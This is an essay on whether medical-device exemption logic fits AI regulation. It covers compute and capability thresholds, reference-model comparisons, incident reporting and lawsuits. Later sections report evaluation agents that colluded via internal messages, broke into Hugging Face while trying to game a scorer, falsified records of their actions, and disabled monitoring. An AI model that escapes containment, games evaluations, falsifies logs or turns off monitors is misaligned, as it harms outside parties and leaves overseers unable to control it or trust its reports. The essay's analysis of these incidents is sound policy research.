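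The developer compares the new model with the reference model separately for each systemic risk. It must know the reference model well, including its design and safeguards. The new model must score at most negligibly higher on relevant benchmarks, and the developer must not foresee it causing harm in any materially different way. If the model qualifies, the developer does not need independent outside evaluators for that risk.

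This is closer to a 510(k) than to a device exemption, and the developer's other duties remain.

California legislators proposed a broader exemption in early drafts of SB 1047, a 2024 bill that Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls a stricter predecessor of SB 53. A developer could claim this "limited duty exemption" for a large model by reasonably ruling out that the model had, or came close to having, a hazardous capability. One way was to show that the model would do no better on the relevant benchmarks, and have no greater general ability, than a model that clearly lacked such capabilities or already had an exemption.

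The last option would have allowed chains like those in the 510(k) system. Suppose a developer exempts model A, then exempts B because it is no more capable than A, and then exempts C because it is no more capable than B. If the benchmarks turn out to have missed a dangerous ability in A, all three exemptions are in doubt.

Legislators dropped the exemption in mid-2024, after critics complained that a developer could hardly rule out everything others might do by modifying its model. By then the bill applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train, which already excluded small developers. This threshold probably made the exemption seem unnecessary, since the exemption was meant partly to spare developers of harmless models.

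### The reasons legislators gave

Most of the thresholds are meant to separate the leading companies from everyone else. The EU chose a threshold of 10^25 FLOP "to capture the most advanced models," which only a handful of companies were developing, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024). The Commission must change the threshold when necessary to keep up with the state of the art, and is now reviewing it.

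California's legislature wanted to alert people to serious risks from the most advanced systems while "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier." In its findings, it cited a state working group's report and legislative hearings as evidence that advanced models could be dangerous. It cited no evidence there that models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations are safe, or that a company with $500 million in revenue is riskier than one with $400 million. It also acknowledged that smaller companies' models, or models behind the frontier, "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in the future and may then need another law.

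President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI had already used the 10^26 figure to decide which developers must report to the government, and SB 1047 used it too. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, partly because he thought a law about only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security when smaller specialised models might be just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, which has the same compute threshold. SB 53 imposes much lighter duties, so a badly placed threshold may have seemed to matter less.

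California's Department of Technology must recommend by January 1, 2027, and every year after, whether to update the definitions. It must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will apply, how simple the definitions are and whether outsiders can verify them. The aim is to keep the law focused on models "at the frontier." If the leading models are soon trained with 10^28 operations, the department could recommend a higher threshold, which would excuse models that the law covers now even though they would be no safer than before.

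In July 2026, the congressional sponsors of the original FRONTIER Act proposed duties that varied with a developer's size, and they gave similar reasons. Representative Scott Franklin argued that "not every AI developer should be regulated the same way," according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). His co-sponsor Jay Obernolte said that regulation should keep pace with AI without undermining American innovation.

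In September, Schiff (2026) argued in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* that a law should require independent monitors at all AI companies, citing incidents in which developers lost control of AI agents that worked together. These incidents are better evidence of danger than a general worry, but they happened at a leading developer, so they provide little evidence about where to set a limit below which companies are excused.

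### The rules compared

| Rule | Who escapes the main duties | What everyone else must do | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Models up to 10^25 FLOP, unless tests or the Commission find them as capable as larger ones | Evaluate the model and reduce its risks | In force; line under review |
| EU AI Act, applications | Unlisted uses, narrow procedural tasks, AI in devices that makers certify themselves | Test and assess the system before sale | Duties start in December 2027 and August 2028 |
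| California SB 53 | Models up to 10^26 operations; developers with revenue up to $500 million | Publish a framework and follow it; no set tests | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | The same, plus academic research and Empire AI | The same, and file a disclosure statement | Starts January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | The same as in California | The same, plus a disclosure statement and a yearly audit of compliance | Starts in 2027; framework and audits in 2028 |
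| SAFE AI Act | Models outside its definition of "frontier" | Let government evaluators test models before internal use or release | Discussion draft |
| MONITOR Act | Models that do not count as advanced | Get independent testing and approval before release | Bill |
| FRONTIER Act | Smaller developers had lighter duties in the July version | Undergo independent evaluation; no binding federal safety standards | Revised bill |

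## Would AI thresholds pass the tests applied to devices?

If the FDA treated AI models below a compute threshold as a device type, it would probably not exempt all of them. Although most are surely harmless, a model just under the threshold can gain dangerous abilities after training, and the computation needed for any given ability falls every year. Capability thresholds track the danger more closely, but someone has to test a model to find out whether it falls below one.

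### Compute as a first filter

A regulator has to choose which models to test, and Heim and Koessler (2024) argue in *Training Compute Thresholds* that training computation is currently the best basis for that choice. More computation generally makes a model better at predicting its training data, which tends to make it more capable, and more capable models can do more harm. A developer can also estimate the total before training begins, when there is no model to test yet, so a law can require precautions during training, such as protecting the model from theft.

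The total computation used to train a model is easy to calculate and hard to fake. A developer could adjust a model to score badly on one benchmark without making it much less useful, but using less computation with the same methods makes the whole model weaker. A company that rents out the chips can confirm the total without seeing the training data or the model's design. A high threshold also spares universities and most start-ups, because few of them can afford to reach it. At the prices Heim and Koessler assumed in 2024, a training run of 10^25 FLOP cost about $7 million and one of 10^26 FLOP about $70 million.

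Regulators use rough filters like this in other fields. The US Environmental Protection Agency begins an ecological risk assessment by checking whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration. The EU puts extra duties on online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users, though a platform with 44 million may be no safer. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) points out that thresholds impose a sharp cutoff on risks that mostly vary continuously, so any threshold is a compromise with what people can measure.

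In the inequality for deciding when review is worthwhile, *p* is the chance that a product is dangerous. The claim is that *p* is tiny for most small models. This is very likely right for a language model trained with 10^22 FLOP, a thousandth of the EU's threshold.

Heim and Koessler claim little more than this. They call training computation a "very crude proxy" for risk and want a model's safeguards to depend on further tests, not the compute total. The FDA used its Device Priority Model similarly, to choose devices for closer analysis. But a low score did not by itself exempt a device, and its maker had to keep filing 510(k)s until the FDA decided otherwise. A model below a compute threshold is exempt without anyone examining it. The defence is therefore a better reason to scrutinise models with high totals than to exempt models with low ones.

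### A record with little in it

Suppose the device type is "models trained with no more than 10^25 FLOP." The EU excuses most of these models from evaluation. The FDA's first factor is whether the type has a significant history of misleading claims or of risks inherent in the product.

A short list of known incidents would be weak evidence that these models are safe. Most of their developers have no duty to report incidents, and the victim of a fraudulent email can't tell whether a model wrote it, or which one. Harrison.ai cited a shortage of reports as evidence that radiology software was safe, but the FDA refused to rely on it, even though makers of that software had to report injuries.

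There is some evidence of inherent risk. *Small models, big threats* (2026) tracked open-source language models and found that compact ones were becoming more capable and more efficient. It argues that the harmful campaigns it studied would need only modest computing power, and that developers are quickly fitting the abilities of large systems into models that run on consumer devices. This is a reason to worry about misuse of small models, but it is weaker evidence than a record of actual misuse.

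ESM3, a model for designing proteins, was trained with about 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the EU's threshold. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that ESM3 could help someone with certain stages of creating a biological threat, and that the European Commission should therefore designate it as having systemic risk. The Commission may not have the power to do this, since its own test for a general-purpose model refers to generating language. But a single threshold suits different kinds of model badly, because a model trained only on proteins can be among the best in its field after far less training than a leading chatbot needs.

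Heim and Koessler accept that some models with little training could be dangerous, and say that other rules should partly deal with them. This is reasonable if those rules exist.

Misleading claims seem less worrying. Developers can tune a model to do well on popular benchmarks so that it looks more capable than it is. This may disappoint buyers, but it makes regulators more cautious. Exaggerated scores on safety tests are the exception, because they make regulators less cautious.

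### What makes a model safe?

The second factor is whether people know which characteristics a safe product needs. For a wheeled stretcher, these include strong joints and reliable brakes. The amount of computation used in training describes how the developer made an AI model, not a characteristic the model needs to be safe. It indicates danger only insofar as computation leads to accurate prediction, accurate prediction to ability, and ability to harm.

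Each link is imperfect, and the errors can add up. If each of the three links had a correlation of 0.8 and the errors were unrelated, computation and harm would have a correlation of only about 0.51 (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). Nobody has measured the actual correlations. The last link is probably the weakest, because harm also depends on who wants to misuse a model and how well their targets can defend themselves.

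The AI researcher Sara Hooker argues in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relationship between computation and risk is too uncertain, and changing too quickly, to base laws on. She also argues that people overestimate how well they can predict which abilities appear at which scale. Heim and Koessler reply that she pays too little attention to what thresholds are for. Their reply is good if a threshold only decides which models get a closer look, but it does not help a regulator decide whether the models below the threshold are safe.

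Later work gives each side some support. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) uses the amount of computation in a model's main training run to estimate how well the best models built from it perform on a given task. This estimate suits exemption decisions because a regulator needs to know how capable an exempt model could become, rather than how capable a typical one is. If such estimates hold up, regulators could use training computation to estimate a useful upper bound on a model's ability.

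On the other side, OpenAI used less training computation for GPT-5 than for its predecessor GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. The company took a smaller model and spent more on the later stages of training. A regulator who ranked the two by total computation would have put the older, weaker model first. (The same research group expected GPT-6 to reverse this.)

### Changes after training

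Under the third factor, the FDA will accept a harmful change to a device if users would notice it in time or if it adds little risk. This factor is the hardest for AI models just below the threshold to meet.

Developers and customers often train a finished model further, for example to follow instructions or to write better code. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that such improvements can be worth 5 to 20 times as much computation in the original training run, although this further training has usually added only about 1% to the total. Consider a model trained with 4 × 10^24 FLOP:

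| | Computation (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Original training | 4 × 10^24 |
| With 1% more for further training | 4.04 × 10^24 |
| Original training that would give similar ability | 2 × 10^25 to 8 × 10^25 |

The model's training compute is still counted as well below the EU's threshold, but it performs like a model trained with two to eight times the threshold amount. If a model trained with 10^22 FLOP gained as much in proportion, it would perform like one trained with 2 × 10^23 FLOP, which is still only one-fiftieth of the threshold. The exemption therefore looks much safer for models far below the threshold than for those close to it.

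Distillation is another way to get strong abilities from little training. *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026) reports that a distilled model with 8 billion parameters scored 86% on competition mathematics problems, slightly better than a model with 235 billion parameters that reportedly took nearly 60,000 times as much training computation. That ratio is almost certainly misleading, because it seems to leave out the small model's original training. If both models had learned from the same amount of text, the standard formula would put the gap at about 29-fold at most. Even a 29-fold reduction is enough to move a model from well above the EU's threshold to below it.

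Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* notes that distillation makes existing abilities cheaper but does not by itself produce a model that goes beyond its teacher. If the teacher was above the threshold, someone has probably evaluated it, and the results can help regulators predict what the smaller model might do. They don't show whether the smaller model refuses dangerous requests as reliably as its teacher.

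A user can also get more from an unchanged model by letting it work longer or try more often. Suppose a model finds a working way into a computer system once in 100 tries, and the user can check each attempt automatically. After 300 tries, the chance of at least one success is about 95%. *Beyond Training* (2026) suggests that extra computation at the time of use could give a model trained with 10^24 FLOP an ability that would otherwise require 10^26 FLOP of training, and it found that no existing compute threshold counts this extra computation. However, *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) points out that the benefits often level off, so a user might be unable to make good use of most of a 100,000-fold increase in computation for a model like GPT-4.

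Users would often notice such changes, but the factor depends on the person who notices wanting the product to be safe. A laboratory that finds a bad batch of reagent throws it away, whereas someone who has trained a model to write malware notices the change and has no wish to report it.

### How fast the line decays

The fourth factor guards against a type that changes until the original judgment no longer fits. Better algorithms and better training data do this to a compute threshold even if its wording never changes. If the computation needed for a fixed ability falls by a factor of *r* each year, then after *t* years:

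Computation needed = original computation / *r*^*t*

If the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year, an ability that took 10^25 FLOP will take a ninth as much two years later, or about 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP. A new model can then do everything the old one could while using far less compute than the threshold.

The threefold figure comes from a 2024 paper by Anson Ho and colleagues, and Ho now thinks it is too low. When he reviewed the evidence for Epoch AI in February 2026, his best guess was about tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the rate is between twofold and fiftyfold. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of roughly twofold to sixfold a year, based on a 2024 study. At the high end, MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* bases its estimate on the models that reached each level of ability with the least computation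 so far.

| Yearly fall | Needed after one year (FLOP) | Needed after two years (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 5 × 10^24 | 2.5 × 10^24 |
| Threefold | 3.3 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^24 |
| Tenfold | 10^24 | 10^23 |
| Fiftyfold | 2 × 10^23 | 4 × 10^21 |
| Sixtyfold | 1.7 × 10^23 | 2.8 × 10^21 |

Ho's best guess implies that a capability that takes as much training compute as the EU's systemic-risk threshold would take only 10^23 FLOP two years later, which is the level at which the EU starts to count a model as general-purpose.

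These estimates are uncertain. Developers rarely publish how much computation they used, and benchmarks go out of date too quickly to be tracked for long. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) warns that a careless version of its method would produce a rate of 5^12, or about 244 million, a year, because two similar models were released about a month apart and one had used about a fifth of the other's computation. Some estimates also include distilled models but leave out the computation used to train the models they learned from, which makes progress look faster.

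The decay may also be slower for small developers. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that some of the most important improvements help more as training runs get larger. For example, replacing an older model design with the one behind today's chatbots cut the compute needed 6.3-fold at 10^15 FLOP and 26-fold at 3 × 10^16 FLOP. But these experiments were very small, and a developer working just below 10^25 FLOP would presumably get most of the benefit.

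*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of using a model that reaches a given benchmark score falls five- to tenfold a year, partly because of better chips and competition. That price could fall even if training took as much computation as before, so a regulator can't use it to work out how quickly a compute threshold goes out of date.

Tests of hacking ability suggest that the decay is not just an artefact of benchmarks. In 2025, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, found that models anyone can download were 6 to 10 months behind the best models. AISI has since found smaller gaps, though it warned that downloadable models might not repeat the latest jumps in ability. Not all downloadable models are below a compute threshold, but abilities clearly spread quickly.

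Regulators could respond by lowering the threshold, as *The Closing Window* (2026) says they would have to. It adds that rules based on computation would probably stop working altogether if people could eventually train a dangerous model on one consumer graphics card. But there is also pressure to raise the threshold. Training computation for the leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), so a fixed threshold covers more models every year. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projected that 165 models would exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and 81 would exceed 10^26. Raising the threshold to limit the number of models covered would exempt more of them just as models of a given size became more capable.

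An FDA reviewer could still defend an exemption, with an expiry date, for models trained with at most a thousandth of the threshold compute. If the compute needed to reach a given capability fell threefold each year, that margin would last about six years, or three years if it fell tenfold.

### Testing a model to learn whether it needs testing

A capability threshold avoids this decay because it covers any model that reaches it, however little computation the developer used. Capability tests also measure something much closer to the characteristics that matter for safety than computation is, and each tested model adds to the history of its type. A capability threshold would therefore do better than a compute threshold on three of the FDA's four factors. It would do little better on the fourth, hidden changes, because a customer can train a model further after the test and use the result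 untested.

Exempting models below a capability threshold is circular, since someone has to test a model to learn that it can skip testing. The test may also be inconclusive. OpenAI's highest level for hacking ability, "Critical," covers a model that can attack many well-defended real systems without human help. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out this level for a forthcoming model because of the model's strong results in preliminary tests. The company responded cautiously by testing its safeguards more heavily. A rule that exempts models "below Critical" would need to specify how to treat a model when tests can't establish whether it is below that level.

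Cheap screening would make the circularity less of a problem. A developer could run a short test on every model and save the full evaluation for those that do well. *Prescriptive Scaling* could recover its estimates with about 20% of the full testing budget, and with about 5% on some tasks. AISI's optstop tool keeps testing where results are uncertain and stops where they are precise enough. Both save money by estimating scores with less testing, which is most useful when a model is far from the threshold.

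A short test can easily miss an ability that a model shows only some of the time, and an attacker who can keep trying may need only one success. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, AISI's simulation of a 32-step attack on a small company's network. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, and AISI let it use up to 100 million tokens, far more than a short test would probably allow. At a 30% success rate, a test of three attempts would show no successes about 34% of the time. Even ten straight failures are compatible with a success rate as high as 26%, at the usual 95% confidence level.

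A low-effort screening test can reduce this risk by counting partial results. Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, and the next best model completed 16. A reviewer who counted steps would have seen that both were getting close, even if neither had finished.

### From never to always

AISI then built a harder simulated network called Zero Energy, with stronger defences and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 1, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in every completed run (11 and 12 runs, respectively). The older GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it.

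AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, a setup error gave the models extra access at the start, and no staff were defending the network. The results therefore reflect fairly favourable conditions for the models and do not establish what a member of the public could get them to do. But the setup error does not obviously explain the difference between the models.

Suppose a regulator had exempted GPT-5.6 Sol from some safeguard because the model could not break into a well-defended network. On this evidence, the exemption would have been fair for that model, but it would have been a mistake to assume that the next model was probably similar. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 162 on Epoch AI's general index of ability, and GPT-6 Astra scored 166. The best score has recently risen by about 14 points a year, so the two models were only three or four months of progress apart.

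When a task has many steps, a small improvement in reliability at each step can greatly raise the chance of completing the task. If the steps are independent, a model that completes each step of a 32-step attack with 90% reliability finishes the whole attack about 3% of the time. At 99% reliability per step, it finishes about 72% of the time. A test that records only complete successes will therefore make steady progress look like a sudden jump.

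Finer tests support this explanation in part. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compared the same two models on attacks against real software and hardware:

| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

GPT-5.6 Sol could already solve some of these challenges, so it had some relevant ability despite its failures on Zero Energy. But GPT-6 Astra's scores were two to four and a half times as high wherever either model succeeded. The older model's results would have given a regulator some warning, though probably not enough to predict the newer model's results.

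AISI did not predict it either. Its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected Zero Energy to last much longer (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). The institute's forecasts had already underestimated the speed of progress. In November 2025 it estimated that the length of hacking task the best models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February it had cut that estimate to 4.7 months, and newer models then exceeded that trend, as Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports.

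The speed of AI progress matters for rules that let an old assessment stand for a while. The 2025 version of Anthropic's policy allowed up to six months of fine-tuning and similar improvements before a new assessment. In six months, the length of task AI systems can complete grows 1.7-fold if it doubles every eight months and 2.4-fold if it doubles every 4.7 months.

Running the tests is cheap. A typical successful run cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, so its 12 runs cost roughly $2,000 in model usage. Building the test, Zero Energy, took five months, with help from a security firm and a design review by the National Cyber Security Centre. Once a good test exists, the cost of running it on one more model is a poor reason for an exemption. But two models have now solved Zero Energy every time, so it can no longer show which of two dangerous models is more dangerous, and someone will have to pay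 to build another test.

### Models cleared by comparison

The EU's code of practice lets developers avoid some outside testing by comparing a new model with an older one, much as device makers do in a 510(k). Researchers have studied what happens when the older device used for comparison, called the predicate, turns out to be faulty.

*Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations* (2023) examined 156 devices that had come through the 510(k) route and had a recall in the FDA's most serious category between 2017 and 2021. Of the 127 whose predicates the researchers could identify, 56 (44%) had relied on a predicate with a serious recall of its own. Devices cleared later in the chain that had a seriously recalled predicate were 6.4 times as likely to have such a recall themselves as devices in a matched comparison group (95% confidence interval 3.6 to 11.4).

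For comparison, *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process* cites an estimate that about 4.3% of devices rely on a recalled predicate. The two figures may be based on different definitions of a recall, but the gap is large.

These results do not prove that faults pass from one device to the next. A heart pump usually has another heart pump as its predicate, and both are risky however they are reviewed. Matching reduces this problem but may not remove it. A critic quoted by RAPS (2023) also objected that a recall can result from a later change to the product or from unforeseen events, so a predicate may have been sound when a company relied on it.

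A second study partly answers that objection. It found that devices whose predicates had three or more ongoing recalls were 81% more likely than average to be recalled, according to MedTech Dive. If those recalls were under way when the companies applied, the companies and the FDA could have known about them, so hindsight can't explain the result.

A chain can also rest on very little evidence. *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes* traced the predicates of these meshes, which support weak tissue. Eleven products each had more than 100 descendants. Two had been on sale before the 1976 law, and six had no public summary. The other three had summaries that mentioned laboratory tests without giving details and presented no clinical data. The FDA may have had unpublished evidence, but hundreds of later clearances depended on products whose safety outsiders could not check.

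None of this shows that the 510(k) is worse than a full review. The more useful lesson concerns which predicate a company chooses.

An AI developer could make the same mistake with a reference model. Even if the first model is sound, small differences can build up. Suppose a rule ignores improvements of up to two points on a 100-point test, and a developer compares each new model with the one before. The tenth new model could score 20 points higher than the one that evaluators tested, even though each improvement stayed within the limit. The EU's code limits this by normally requiring a fully assessed reference model.

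The choice of test matters as much as the choice of reference model. GPT-6 Astra looks only slightly better than GPT-5.6 Sol on a general index, and a developer might call the difference negligible, but the gap between their scores on Irregular's easy challenges is clearly too large for that. The code's separate comparison for each risk should reveal such a difference if the developer uses hard enough tests.

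The study that MedTech Dive describes also found that devices with older predicates were less likely to be recalled, probably because years of use reveal most of a product's faults. A maker of obstetric forceps can choose a predicate that hospitals have used for decades, but AI developers lack that option. An AI model that old would be useless for comparison, and even a two-year-old model would usually be so much weaker than a new one that the new one could not qualify.

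## Where does the comparison between devices and AI systems break down?

AI systems differ from medical devices in ways that mostly make an exemption riskier. A general-purpose model has no stated use, all its copies share the same faults, and it can do harm before its developer releases it. Regulators would also have to catch a mistaken exemption with newer and narrower rules than those for devices. But some differences favour lighter rules. Developers can often fix a model faster than a manufacturer can fix a device, and most small models closely resemble others already in use.

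### A product without a stated use

An exempt hospital bed is used for one purpose, so FDA staff can list most of what might go wrong with it. A general-purpose language model can draft a letter, explain a cholesterol result or look for a flaw in a bank's software, and its developer can't know in advance what people will ask for.

Anyone can put a language model to a new purpose by typing a sentence, and the developer may never know, which undermines the limits on exemption.

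It also makes the harms harder to list. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, draw a contrast with liver damage from drugs, which researchers know how to detect. They can also estimate its probability from trials and know what it leads to. Nobody has a comparable list of harms for the most capable AI models, let alone probabilities. Testers can try to provoke dangerous behaviour, but mostly in scenarios that someone has already imagined. Carpenter and Ezell compare this with the period before the 2008 crisis, when regulators' stress tests of financial institutions did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

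Regulators also learn by pooling experience. For example, they can estimate a useful failure rate from a thousand patients with the same hip implant. But two companies that build on the same AI model may train it further in different ways and connect it to different tools, so an incident at one may be of little use in judging the risk at the other.

These differences count against exempting general-purpose models as if they were a type of device. They matter much less for a narrow application, such as a program that sorts invoices, because a reviewer could assess it in much the same way as a device.

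### Copies and recalls

A design fault in a surgical stapler is present in every unit, but it harms patients one operation at a time. A fault in an AI model is also in every copy, and millions of people may use the model on the same day. *Safe before sale* (2023), a discussion paper by Merlin Stein and Connor Dunlop for the Ada Lovelace Institute, points out that many companies build products on the same few models, so one failure could cause problems in all those products. This raises *H*, the harm that review could prevent. A fault that affects thousands of people at once is hard to miss, but that doesn't help with faults people rarely notice, such as slightly wrong medical advice.

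How much harm a faulty model causes depends on how the developer distributes it. If people use it through the company's servers, the company can withdraw or replace it for everyone within hours, faster than any recall of surgical staplers. If the company has published the model's weights (the trained parameters), anyone may have a copy, and nobody can recall the copies. The closest device equivalent is a faulty implant already inside patients, but hospitals usually know who those patients are.

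The Ada Lovelace Institute wants lawmakers to compel developers and hosting sites to restrict or retire harmful models. That would stop new downloads from those sites without affecting the copies people already have. A regulator can therefore reverse a mistaken exemption much more easily for a model that runs only on its developer's servers than for one people can download, even if both took the same amount of computation to train.

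### Months instead of decades

Rogers found some evidence that exemption works better for older device types, but an AI model is usually obsolete within a few years. Regulators also need time to learn. Carpenter and Ezell recount that a 1906 law let the US government inspect and remove drugs only after they were on sale. The government began requiring review before sale in the 1930s and proof of effectiveness in 1962.

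Follow-up studies are also slow. Five years after the FDA approved a group of new drugs in 2008, companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to study them further. An AI developer would probably replace its leading model several times in five years.

The speed of AI development is a reason to distrust any exemption that lasts for years without reassessment. It is also a reason to avoid slow reviews, since a developer might move on to its next model before a year-long review ends.

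### The break-in at Hugging Face

Device review comes before sale because an unsold device can do little harm to the public. Patients in clinical trials face risks, but they have agreed to take part. An AI system can harm outsiders while it is still being evaluated, as happened in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models and data.

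To measure how well its models could hack, OpenAI switched off the safeguards that normally stop them. It ran tens of thousands of agents on several models, including one unreleased model, and meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reports that some of the test's tasks were impossible by mistake. Agents stuck on those tasks began looking for ways to cheat, and found that they could leave messages for one another through an internal service. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. They seem to have been trying mainly to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked.

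Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI linked it to its own testing, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. The agents had gained access to five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

METR's account is independent but limited. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI, which chose the dates they could study and could remove non-public information from the report. The researchers had so much material that they relied heavily on often unreliable AI agents to analyse it. METR took no payment, but it acknowledges that worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators influenced some drafting decisions.

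Requiring approval before release would not have prevented this attack, because OpenAI was not releasing anything. The EU's AI Act does not cover models that a company uses only for research and development, and the break-in is good evidence against exempting the most capable models in this way.

This harm came from an evaluation, which also complicates the case for evaluation. The cost of a review, *C*, includes the risk of running the tests as well as the money. That risk is a better argument for securing test environments than for skipping tests, because a company that never tests a model for hacking ability may learn about it when a customer uses the model in an attack. The incident provides little evidence about small models, and a model too weak to break out of a test environment is also safer to test.

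### Which failures companies must report

A regulator that has exempted something by mistake needs to find out. AI laws in California and New York set shorter deadlines than the device rules but cover far fewer events:

| | Medical devices | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, from 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Nearly all makers, exempt or not | Developers of models above 10^26 operations | The same |
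| What they must report | Deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions | "Critical safety incidents" | "Critical safety incidents" |
| Usual deadline | 30 days | 15 days | 72 hours |
| What the public sees | A searchable database | A yearly anonymised summary, from 2027 | A yearly anonymised summary, from 2028 |

Both states also require a developer to alert the authorities within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. In New York, the 72 hours start once a developer has enough facts to reasonably believe an incident has occurred, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Members of the public can also report incidents in both states.

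California's definition of a critical safety incident, in the text from AGORA, covers four kinds of event. Three involve death, injury or a catastrophe, such as a cyberattack that does more than $1 billion of damage. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Deception during an evaluation designed to provoke it does not count.

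KQED reported in July that OpenAI did not have to report the Hugging Face attack because the law excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. That seems to read the exclusion too broadly, since it covers tests designed to provoke deception and OpenAI was testing hacking. In August, METR reported that agents had looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions, and that about 7% of the records it evaluated contained small falsifications. A regulator could call this deception that undermines monitoring. OpenAI could reply that the agents were trying to fool the automatic scorer, not its staff, and that this did not raise the risk of catastrophe. KQED may be right that no report was due, but the law's text does not settle the question.

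The definition of a critical safety incident clearly excludes lesser failures. For example, it does not cover an AI agent that breaks into a company and causes $10 million of damage without hurting anyone or deceiving its developer. Under medical device rules, a surgical stapler that jams may be reportable even if the patient isn't injured. Reports of such malfunctions were a warning of more serious stapler failures.

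California's attorney general says in the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that OpenAI has admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. According to Xinhua's summary of the complaint, the company had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. The two counts may not use the same definition. But the state learned the higher number only after opening an investigation, and it says OpenAI still refuses to describe all the incidents in detail.

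The FDA can send inspectors to a device factory, but METR's researchers needed an invitation from OpenAI. The Decoder reports that METR has since called for independent investigations of such incidents, which would examine whether particular training caused the behaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes would work.

### Who pays for the harm

Lawsuits are another check on exempt devices, and Rogers credits them with most of the improvement he found after exemption. They are a less certain check on AI developers because, according to a 2024 memo from the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, it is hard to establish who is liable for harm from AI and to prove that the AI caused it. The institute adds that doctors and insurers can refuse to prescribe or pay for a bad drug even if the regulator has approved it. Someone who downloads an AI model usually has no such protection.

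Proving what happened may sometimes be easier with an AI system than with a device. In the stapler lawsuit, someone had thrown the stapler away, whereas a hosted model can leave a detailed log. But the developer holds that log, and a model running on someone's own computer may leave none.

On November 16, 2026, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, calling it "entirely foreseeable" in the complaint. The state argues that OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew to be dangerous, while assuring the public that it had them under control. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit appears to single out the company over a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and he pointed to the reports OpenAI has published and the safeguards it has strengthened (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

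The state is suing under its unfair competition and public nuisance laws. It wants a court to order changes at OpenAI, make the company give up any profits from the alleged violations, and impose penalties of $2,500 per violation on each of two defendants. If the court counted 80 losses of control as one violation each per defendant, the penalties would total $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. The court could count violations differently, and an order to change how the company tests its models could cost far more.

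Even if California wins, the case may not settle whether a person harmed by an AI agent can claim compensation as an injured patient can, though other cases might. Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* reports that a public interest law nonprofit has also sued to hold OpenAI liable for the attack. PPC Land (2026) reports that Florida's suit over ChatGPT, filed in June, includes claims of negligence and of strict liability, which does not require proof of carelessness. Lawyers often plead several theories at once, so the filing doesn't show that Florida's lawyers expect every claim to succeed. New York's RAISE Act expressly gives private individuals no right to sue under it.

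This uncertainty makes it risky to rely on lawsuits instead of evaluation. The smaller developers exempt from the main duties in state laws are also the least able to pay for the damage from a large accident.

### Where lighter rules make sense

The main argument for lighter rules is that companies can often correct software quickly, and a regulator can tolerate more mistakes if they are fixed within days. After the July attack, for example, OpenAI said it was isolating its test environments better, restricting internet access and adding monitoring.

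But a quick correction may be incomplete. In October, OpenAI reported that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and turn off monitoring, according to Boone. Customers may also keep using the old version, as many did with Epic's first sepsis model.

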